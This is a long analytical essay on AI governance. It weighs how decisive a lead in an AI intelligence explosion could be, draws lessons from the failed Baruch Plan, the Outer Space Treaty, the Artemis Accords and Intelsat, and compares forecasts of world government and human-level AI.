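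The ECI shows one clear increase in the pace of AI progress, not continuing acceleration. Epoch AI found that frontier models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and the trend since September 2024 has been linear.

Forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In an August 2025 study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8%. Both groups answered before most of the growth in AI coding that OpenAI reported.

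Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. Suppose training a model takes two computing steps and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that step becomes, the other still needs as much computing as before, so overall progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A shortage of chips could also stall progress, because AI research needs many experiments as well as good ideas. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training runs only 10%.

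Dependence on chips also makes an intelligence explosion less concentrated. A project that needs more and more chips relies on chipmakers, power companies and local planning authorities, any of which could delay it. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Acceleration might also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. A project that was far ahead only in those fields could not automate the economy or build an army, although it might be very good at breaking into its rivals' computers.

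### Why a short lead could still be decisive

Defenders of the argument can reply that a lead of a few months is worth more when progress is faster. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that developers that differ only slightly in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power when progress accelerates.

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, and some measure of capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage then depends on the doubling time. The figures below calculate that advantage for this hypothetical case and are not a forecast.

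| Capability doubles every | Doublings in a four-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 | 2-fold |
| Two months | 2 | 4-fold |
| One month | 4 | 16-fold |
| Two weeks | 8.7 | about 400-fold |

With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader is one doubling ahead, and the follower has a reasonable chance of remaining a serious competitor. If the doubling time is two weeks, the same lead is almost nine doublings, and the follower might be unable to compete with the leader or even to defend itself.

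The 400-fold figure assumes that capability keeps doubling every two weeks for the whole four months. If the spurt ended after six weeks, the leader would have gained three doublings, or eightfold, and the follower could make the same gains in its own spurt. The spurt's length therefore matters as much as its speed, and the bottlenecks in Cunningham and colleagues' model would affect its length most.

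The lag could also change. Followers might shorten it by stealing the leader's model or hiring its staff. A leader that stopped releasing its systems might lengthen it, because followers would have less to imitate.

It is also unclear how much power a 400-fold advantage in capability would bring. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate even if only a few of them survive an attack. To dominate such a state by force, the leading project would have to disable nearly all of its weapons at once. Benchmark scores and measures of research productivity give almost no indication of whether a superintelligence could do that.

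## Nuclear weapons: the attempt at international control, 1944 to 1951

If a new technology frightened them enough, states might also create a world authority by agreement within a few years. The closest thing to a test of this came after the Second World War. In June 1946, ten months after destroying Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international body controlled atomic energy everywhere. No such body was created, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

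### The first proposals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem of controlling the atomic bomb before it existed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on control. He wanted a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how control would work. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but the president had begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

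American officials had similar ideas. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the science, though not the manufacturing details, and setting up international inspections. In November 1945 Bush proposed doing this in stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific knowledge and then inspect atomic plants everywhere. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage.

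The United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), the Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages, and the Soviets accepted this mainly in return for placing it close to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The stages and the veto later became two of the main disputes. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bomb became public, the General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote.

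### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The United States still had no detailed plan to put before the commission. The State Department gave the job of writing one to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and then led the drafting. They finished the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

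The consultants rejected a system based mainly on inspection because most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb. If states were allowed to run the plants that carry out these steps, an inspector who found one would have to work out what its owners intended. Giving an international body the sole right to run them would make any national plant a violation, whatever its purpose, though inspectors would still have to look for secret plants.

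The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and operate all uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that made material for bombs. It would also do its own research, partly because interesting work would attract able staff. States could keep research reactors and power stations, under licence and inspection.

The proposed agency came close to a world authority, but it had no force of its own. The consultants wanted to spread its plants among countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would gain a large advantage. Acheson and Conant called the scheme a "warning device". It would alert other states if one began to build bombs, and those states would decide how to respond.

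The line between safe and dangerous work depended on the consultants' belief that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would "denature" it, making it useless for bombs unless someone undertook a large and conspicuous effort to reverse the process. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Wu found that 25 years later nobody had shown it to work. Without denaturing, ordinary power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to control far more of each country's industry. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

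### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and insisted on changes. The version he read to the commission on 14 June 1946 became known as the Baruch Plan.

Some of the changes protected private industry. Mining executives had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and a mining engineer in his delegation doubted that any agency could manage all the world's deposits. Baruch's plan gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a term vague enough to let private companies keep mining under the Authority's supervision.

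His main addition was punishment. A state that built a bomb, or took over work reserved for the Authority, would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

Baruch had found a real gap in the consultants' plan, which included no penalties. But Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all thought that abolishing the veto would not fill it. Wallace pointed out that if one party broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, up to declaring war, with or without the Council's approval. If they were unwilling to fight a great power, a Council vote would not change that. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had almost no strategic value. It mattered politically, though, because the United States and its allies dominated the Council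 and the veto protected the Soviet Union from being outvoted. Baruch had also made so much of the issue at home that he could hardly retreat from it.

### The Soviet reply and the votes

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that began with disarmament. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own law. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information and another would work out how to check compliance. The veto would stay. In July he rejected the American plan "either as a whole or in their separate parts", and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious".

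The commission approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote could not bring about international control, because no scheme could work without the Soviet Union. The second report passed in September 1947, also by ten votes, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. By then the Soviets had offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but they would not let inspectors live in the country and proposed almost nothing for finding undeclared plants.

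In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its work that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but it had no power to impose the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Assembly suspended the commission's work that November and dissolved it in January 1952.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

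Each government wanted to begin with the step that required the biggest concession from the other. The Americans wanted a working system of control before they gave up their bombs, and both the consultants and Baruch proposed starting with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The order mattered because either side might withdraw partway through.

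| Order of steps | What the United States would lose if the deal collapsed halfway | What the Soviet Union would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, then disarmament | Little, since it would still have its bombs and factories | The secrecy of its uranium and atomic plants, which American bombers could then attack |
| Disarmament, then inspection | Its bombs, and with them its answer to the larger Soviet army | Almost nothing, since it had no bombs and could keep working on one in secret |

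The Americans had reasons for their order of stages besides keeping an advantage. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union kept much larger forces. Bush argued that if control came in a single step, the Soviets would end up militarily superior. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith, and expected some unrelated crisis to threaten the scheme before it was complete.

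Wallace explained the Soviet side to Truman in July 1946. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know about its scientific progress or its uranium. The United States was asking to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs throughout most of the transition.

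A fair schedule would have had to leave both sides about equally exposed at every stage, but the two had very different things to give up. A better schedule would also not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret weapons programme may also reveal enough to make the inspected state vulnerable, a trade-off between transparency and security that Zaidi and Dafoe take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied Washington without appearing to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

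Neither government seems to have wanted a deal by then, either. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required serious concessions, because they expected the American lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years. Few people could challenge his estimate, because it relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

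Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policy would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor. They acknowledge that historians have studied Soviet decisions much less than American ones, so this judgement is less certain about the Soviet side.

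### The movement for a world government

Some people thought that controlling atomic energy was too modest a goal. They argued that each state would have a reason to break any weapons agreement as long as states could go to war, so the world needed a government that could make and enforce law. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer, made this case in *The Anatomy of Peace*, a 1945 bestseller. Albert Einstein became its most famous supporter. In 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which soon had tens of thousands of members. Most members wanted a federation with only enough power to prevent war, which would leave domestic affairs to its member states.

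Officials were often dismissive. The State Department called Einstein's proposals naive, and George Kennan, one of its leading experts on the Soviet Union, judged the atomic scientists politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" after meetings with them in 1946. The idea had more support in Congress. In June 1949, members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution declaring that developing the United Nations into a world federation should be a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. More than 100 of the 435 members sponsored it, including future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. The resolution was nonbinding, and Congress never adopted it.

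The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had a more forceful plan. In 1946 he argued that a third world war would come sooner or later unless an international government held the atomic bomb. He wanted to create that government while only the United States had the bomb, since the Soviet Union would soon have one too. He said the Americans and their allies should form it, invite the Soviets to join, and put pressure on them if they refused, even at the risk of war. Russell expected the Soviets to give way. One listener recalled that in a later speech he went further and called for an atomic attack before the Soviets had the bomb.

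Others reached similar conclusions without Russell's interest in world government. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Several American generals also favoured preventive war.

The United States was much less able to carry out such a threat than its monopoly suggested. It had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. A January 1946 war plan called for 196, because secrecy kept even the planners from knowing the true number. The Air Force didn't know where many of its targets were, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Americans were also tired of war. The monopoly lasted four years and never amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. This is a caution about AI, because a state can have a revolutionary weapon to itself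 and still lack the stockpile, intelligence and public support it would need to rule the others.

Russell's prediction of war has not come true so far. Even if his threat had succeeded, the Soviet Union would have joined under duress, and the new government would have had to keep it in by force. In Wendt's terms, this would have been recognition under coercion, which he expects to be unstable.

The movement for world government faded soon after its best showing in Congress. The Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and the Korean War began in June 1950. As suspicion of communism grew, several state legislatures withdrew their endorsements of world federation. The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 had given Western countries a form of collective security that did not require Soviet consent. The movement also had no counterpart in the Soviet Union. When Einstein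 appealed for world government in 1947, four Soviet scientists replied publicly that it would be a cover for American domination.

### What states agreed later

International control returned in a weaker form. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's speech. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Unlike the Authority Lilienthal proposed, it does not own the world's mines or run its nuclear industry. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

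The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, almost 24 years after the Baruch Plan. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in exchange for access to civilian technology. Nearly every state has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

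*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty mainly restricted other states, so neither superpower had to trust the other with its survival.

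Fear of the bomb produced a serious plan for a world authority within a year, but it took a generation to agree on a much weaker system of a treaty and an inspectorate. In the meantime, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested weapons by 1964.

### Lessons from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe are less pessimistic than the outcome might suggest, and find it "amazing" that the debate got as far as it did. A shocking new technology and a sense that ordinary politics had failed turned an extreme proposal into official American policy. Scientists were essential because they could explain the danger and draft a workable plan, though Truman's inner circle shut them out of later decisions.

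International control had broad but weak support. Some officials wanted to prevent an arms race, some to keep atomic policy inside their own department, and some to embarrass the Soviet Union when it refused. Stimson, the secretary of war, at first wanted Soviet political concessions in return for atomic information. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he was proposing instead that the Soviets refrain from building a bomb while the West promised not to use its own. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials near the end of their careers, because they can back an idealistic policy at little personal risk.

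Public fear did not consistently lead to support for an international authority either. About 70% of Americans polled in September 1945 opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. In October, 67% wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 then reduced both public and official support for cooperation.

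Secrecy did further damage by letting Groves win arguments with information that others could not see and by hiding his error about Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that trying to cooperate can reveal military secrets or offend allies, and that preventive war can attract respectable supporters when talks fail. They caution that these lessons come from a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result.

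### How far AI resembles the bomb

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Much of this literature is about which part of AI governments could control as they tried to control uranium. The usual answer is advanced chips, which are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. However, Sastry and colleagues, whose study Hatz includes, point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Unlike plutonium, a trained model's weights can also be copied, so someone who obtains them can skip the training.

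Civilian and dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate. Lilienthal's consultants could treat any national plant of certain types as a violation because only a few industries needed such plants. A large data centre might be training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers, so inspectors would again have to judge what its owners were doing. The consultants relied on denaturing to solve a milder version of this problem, and they were wrong. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it focuses on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. That seems more plausible for very large training runs than for small ones or stolen models.

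Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that signed an AI agreement would first have to impose it on some of its most valuable companies. Yet governments have legal power over companies on their territory, and private interests also influenced the nuclear negotiations. In 1946, a few mining executives helped persuade Baruch to weaken the proposal for international ownership, even though the atomic industry barely existed, and AI companies have far more money at stake.

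AI has also not yet caused a disaster as visible as Hiroshima, and several of the works Hatz reviewed find no agreement about AI's risks comparable to the reaction in 1945. Such a disaster would probably make strong measures easier to propose, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think it would be enough. Hiroshima did not produce a world authority, and it convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb.

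Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in how much an extra advantage is worth. A state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, which helped make later nuclear agreements possible. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so rivals might never reach a level where both are content to stop.

Some differences make international control more promising for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. AI research is more open than atomic physics was in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did.

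Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what may fail and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. This defence risks counting both similarities and differences as evidence that the comparison works. The failure in 1946 is a warning for AI only if its causes are also present today.

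The dispute over sequence meets that test better than most, because it arose from one side being ahead and neither trusting the other to finish what it started, which did not depend on uranium. A country leading in AI would similarly want proof that inspections worked before it held back, and its rival would hesitate to open its laboratories while the leader kept its advantage. But the gap is much smaller now, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months, whereas the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States. A balanced schedule should be easier to design when both sides have similar things to give up, unless AI progress becomes so fast that seven months is a decisive lead.

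## Space: how rival states shared a new technology

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Within ten years, the Soviet and American governments, which had failed to agree over the bomb, accepted common rules for space in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. That treaty was an agreement on restraint. States also cooperated through a joint operation, Intelsat, founded in 1964, in which a group of them owned and ran a satellite network. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat during the Cold War, so Intelsat mainly shows how a leading state can cooperate with its allies.

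### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) bans its parties from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, including in orbit and on the Moon, and from claiming territory there. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but allows soldiers to take part in peaceful work.

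The treaty does not stop a nuclear missile from passing through space on its way to a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. It also does not expressly ban conventional weapons in orbit, although some analysts read its emphasis on peaceful purposes as banning them. Any party can leave on a year's notice.

The treaty also provides few ways to detect cheating. The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* reports that the treaty has no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the United Nations, scientists and the public about space activities. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return. But a hidden bomb would be on a satellite in Earth orbit or a rocket awaiting launch, and parties have no right to inspect either.

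The treaty makes each government responsible for what its private companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The treaty could therefore cover companies without asking them to sign it. An AI treaty would also have to find a way to cover private companies.

### Why both superpowers signed

In 1957 the United States and its allies proposed reserving space for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union refused because it was about to launch Sputnik and test its first intercontinental missile. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty*, the United Nations took a new interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of space. In October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put them there, and in December it adopted legal principles for space exploration. The superpowers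 submitted separate draft treaties in June 1966 and agreed on a text within six months. The US Senate approved it unanimously.

The terms help explain why agreement was much easier than in 1946. Neither side had to destroy anything or open its weapons factories, so they had no reason to argue over who should go first. The treaty let both keep the Earth-based missiles with which they could already attack each other, and a bomb in orbit would have added little. Nobody had yet landed on the Moon, and the ban on territorial claims assured each side that the other could not claim it by getting there first.

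The Soviet Union rejected the 1957 proposals when they threatened a weapon it wanted, and signed the treaty ten years later when the rules did not restrict that weapon. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can rule out a new kind of competition before either has invested heavily in it, but much weaker evidence that they will give up something they value.

### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

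The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979, went further by declaring the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties promised to set up an international regime to manage mining once mining became feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries. The agreement took effect in 1984, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed it, and France and India signed but did not ratify it.

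The countries able to reach the Moon had the most to lose from the Moon Agreement. The 1967 treaty bans claims to territory but leaves open who owns extracted minerals, so a space power could hope to keep them. The Moon Agreement would have required it to share them under rules that nobody had written yet. In the United States, the L5 Society, which promoted space settlements, campaigned against the agreement as a threat to private enterprise. Lunar mining was still decades away, so this opposition shows that states may refuse to share even a distant and uncertain gain.

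States later took a different approach. In October 2020, the United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, ten principles for civil activity in space that include transparency, emergency assistance, the release of scientific data and ways to avoid interfering with one another's missions. Under the accords, mining does not in itself amount to claiming territory. The accords apply only to governments and do not cover national security, as *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* explains.

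The founders of the Accords agreed on a text and invited others to sign it, instead of seeking a consensus at the United Nations. NASA counted 76 signatories in September 2026, and Vietnam became the 78th in October, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026). Members meet twice a year and have agreed on recommendations about sharing data and registering missions. They also benefit from membership, because NASA has invited all of them to contribute to its planned Moon base. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and later withdrew from the Moon Agreement.

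Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (May 2026) lists neither Russia nor China as a member. The Accords have spread quickly among countries willing to work with the United States, but they do not cover the two countries whose lunar plans are most likely to conflict with American ones. The less detailed rules of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty still govern relations with those two.

### How Intelsat began

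Intelsat grew out of the same rivalry. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first astronaut, but the United States led in communications satellites. In May 1961 President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite network in the speech that also committed the country to a Moon landing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes what followed.

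The United States could have built the satellite network alone. AT&T, which carried nearly all American international calls, was the most likely builder. Most of its business was with Europe, and it planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. The government wanted to reach developing countries before they turned to communism. It therefore preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. The government also needed other countries' consent to build those stations and to reserve radio frequencies.

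In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph carriers could hold half of its shares and the public the other half. The United States then negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

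An interim agreement opened for signature and took effect on 20 August 1964. COMSAT managed the system under a committee of the members. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares, received a return on their investment and could use the resulting inventions without paying royalties. When bids for a contract were equally good, the committee was to spread the work among member countries roughly in line with their shares.

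Intelsat controlled access to its satellites, though it had no inspectors or army. Ground stations needed the committee's approval to use the satellites, and the committee could penalise members that fell behind on their payments. The United States also had a monopoly on the rockets needed to launch a Western rival, and in 1965 it barred launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

### Voting by share

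Each member's votes equalled its share of the investment, which the negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. The initial American share was almost certainly 61.0%, the figure in the annex to the agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought puts it at 60.1%, but the annex's figures add up to exactly 100.

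| Founding members | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Fifteen European states, including Britain with 8.4% | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win them alone if enough other members attended. But fourteen kinds of decision, such as the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the American votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so the Americans also needed some European support.

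A second rule limited how long Europe could delay certain urgent decisions, including those on launches and the satellites for global coverage. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the extra votes Washington needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the number Canada, Australia and Japan held together. If those three sided with Washington, even a united Europe could not block the decision. In practice, Forethought reports, members made most decisions unanimously.

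New members reduced existing members' shares proportionally, but together they could hold no more than 17% of the votes. At that limit, the United States would have kept a majority of about 50.6%. Many developing countries joined on these terms. UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) lists Algeria, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iraq among the parties.

### The permanent agreement and privatisation

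Europe accepted American control because it was temporary. The interim agreement required a conference on permanent terms, and everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk by then. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, and was willing to give up influence later in return for control at the start.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. In 1969 it met its main goal of covering the whole world, about two years after the target in the agreement. Negotiations over the permanent terms also began in 1969. The members had hoped to bring the terms into force by January 1970 but did not do so until February 1973.

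The permanent agreement tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much their country used the system. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held. A country with 40% could block the first route but not the second, so the United States lost its absolute veto. COMSAT's role as manager also ended, after a transition that lasted until 1979. Every state had one vote in a new assembly, which dealt mainly with general policy.

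The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, but it had little reason to. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so a voting system based on international traffic would probably have given it a small share of the votes in an organisation its rival controlled. It set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but this remained small.

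Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its rules required it to charge everyone the same rates, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. After the Cold War, the United States had less interest in paying for goodwill, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Its history suggests that a joint project can lose its founders' support once it has served their purpose.

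### How long agreement took

The comparison below runs from the first demonstration of a technology to the date when states could sign an agreement about it.

| Agreement | First capability | Open for signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim | First communications satellite, December 1958 | August 1964 | 5 years 8 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | First satellite, October 1957 | January 1967 | 9 years 3 months |
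| Moon Agreement | First people on the Moon, July 1969 | December 1979 | 10 years 5 months |
| Intelsat, permanent | First communications satellite, December 1958 | August 1971 | 12 years 8 months |

All four were faster than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened 23 years after Hiroshima. These gaps depend on the starting point, however. The 1958 satellite was an experiment, and the first live television broadcast by satellite came only in July 1962, two years before the interim agreement. The Moon Agreement came before anyone could mine the Moon.

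Intelsat was the quickest agreement to negotiate, partly because its founders left out their rival and most of the world and postponed the hardest questions. It still took two years. If the lead in AI keeps changing hands at its recent pace, it will do so many times in two years, so even an agreement reached as quickly as Intelsat's might take effect under very different technical conditions from those its negotiators had in mind.

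### Which of these conditions AI shares

Breaking the Outer Space Treaty would have brought either superpower little immediate benefit, whereas a more capable AI model can earn money and strengthen an army as soon as it is ready. Rivals might still agree to ban uses of AI that neither wants, as they did with nuclear weapons in orbit, but such a ban would do little to slow development. A limit on capability would require the leading states to give up a large gain, as the Moon Agreement did, and they would have far better reason to expect the gain from AI soon.

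Neither space agreement offers much help with verification. The treaty included little of it, and Intelsat hardly needed it, because members could see who had paid and a ground station could not use the system without approval. A joint AI project could also refuse to serve members that broke its rules, but this would not reveal whether a member was secretly training its own model.

AI does offer members a profit, probably a much larger one than satellites did. Forethought argues that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share of the benefits could be worth an enormous amount. This argument is strongest for countries that could not build the technology themselves, like the European states in 1964. For a country that expects to win, bigger profits are also a reason not to share. Private companies are a further obstacle, because they now own almost all of the specialised AI chips.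 The American government could set aside AT&T's plans because it had paid for much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets.

AI's military value makes it even harder to share. Armed forces built their own satellite networks and left Intelsat to run a commercial one. A general-purpose AI system could serve both purposes, so an owner who shared it as a commercial product would also be giving its partners military technology. Forethought acknowledges this problem and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies.

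The United States is again the leading developer, which is one reason Forethought bases its proposal for an international AGI project on Intelsat. But it now depends on its allies more than it did in 1964. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines that have no substitute yet. Those countries could demand better terms than Europe got, which might make a deal fairer but slower to reach. Washington might also be less willing to promise a later renegotiation. It did so in 1964 because it expected its lead to shrink, and it would not have that reason now if it expected an intelligence explosion to widen its lead.

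American dominance also meant that the Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm, since the Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, came seven years later and never became a serious competitor. But Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so a project that included the United States and its allies but not China would face a strong competitor from the start, and its members would still feel pressure to race.

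## Comparing the dates: which is likely to come first

Forecasters have estimated dates for both events, though far more of them have done so for human-level AI. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, covers both. Its question on world government is *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* In December 2024, 145 forecasters put the chance at 6%, and the site showed a range from 2% to 16.7%. By October 2025, 147 forecasters put it at 7%.

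The 80% threshold is looser than the usual definition of a world government, which requires it to rule every state. China has less than a fifth of the world's people and output, so a government of every other country could qualify without China, which builds some of the best AI. The 7% estimate is also weak. About 13 times as many people have forecast general AI on the same site, and few of today's forecasters will live to find out in 2100 whether they were right.

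Individual thinkers offer little evidence to weigh against it. In a 1950 passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Is World Government Inevitable?*, Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or one government would hold all the major weapons of war. None of the three happened. Wendt's guess also varies between versions of his article. One gives "100–200(?) years", but in another, dated January 2003, he expected a world state "within 100 years".

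### Forecasts of human-level AI

Three groups supply the main AI forecasts. Metaculus has a question on the first general AI system. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, reports its latest results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel.

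| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One software system passes a two-hour conversation test against hostile judges, among other tests | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
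| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could take over every occupation | Same survey as above | 2098 |

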